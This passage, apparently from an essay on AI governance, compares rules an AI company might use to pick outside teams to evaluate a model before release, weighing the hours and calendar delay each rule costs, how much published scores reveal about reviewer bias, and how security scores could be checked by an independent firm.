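| Weighted score | 104 | 10 | Whether the company used the weights it announced and added up correctly |
| Staff choice | 26 | 3 | Who won |
| Threshold, then peer ranking | 84 | 12 | Whether the winners had the best mean ranks among the teams that passed |
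| Two by peer ranking, one by staff | 62 | 9 | How two of the three teams won |

The last column assumes that the company publishes the winners' names, the ranks and scores it used, and the weights. It may have to delay publishing them until it releases the model.

The delay that selection causes matters more than the hours of work it takes. Even the most labor-intensive rule takes only about 35 hours of work per place. If each place were as large as Apollo's at OpenAI, with roughly 500 working days of research, selection would add less than 1% to the work. But Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Of the ten working days in a 14-day notice period, staff choice would leave seven for testing, peer ranking two, and the weighting scheme none.

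The company could save time by checking security in advance, because a team's security depends little on which model it will study. If the results stayed valid for a year, the threshold rule would take about as long as ordinary peer ranking in later rounds. Alternatively, the company could rank all eight proposals first and check teams from the top until three passed. It would check Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm, reject Ash, and choose the same winners in 72 hours of work instead of 84. But reviewers would read proposals from teams that had no chance of a place.

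Published scores would not always show whether a reviewer was biased. If Nina ranked Cedar last, an outsider could see that Lena ranked it second and Marc fifth, but honest reviewers often disagree about as much, as ALMA's do. The outsider would have good reason to question Nina's ranking only if they knew about her work with Elm, so publishing the reviewers' declared ties is as important as publishing their scores.

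Security scores are harder to check because the evidence for them could help an attacker. The company could tell Ash privately why it got a 4, and Ash could ask an independent security firm to repeat the check. That would protect Ash from an unfair score, but it would not show whether the company had scored Oak too generously. To find that out, the firm would also have to check some of the winners.
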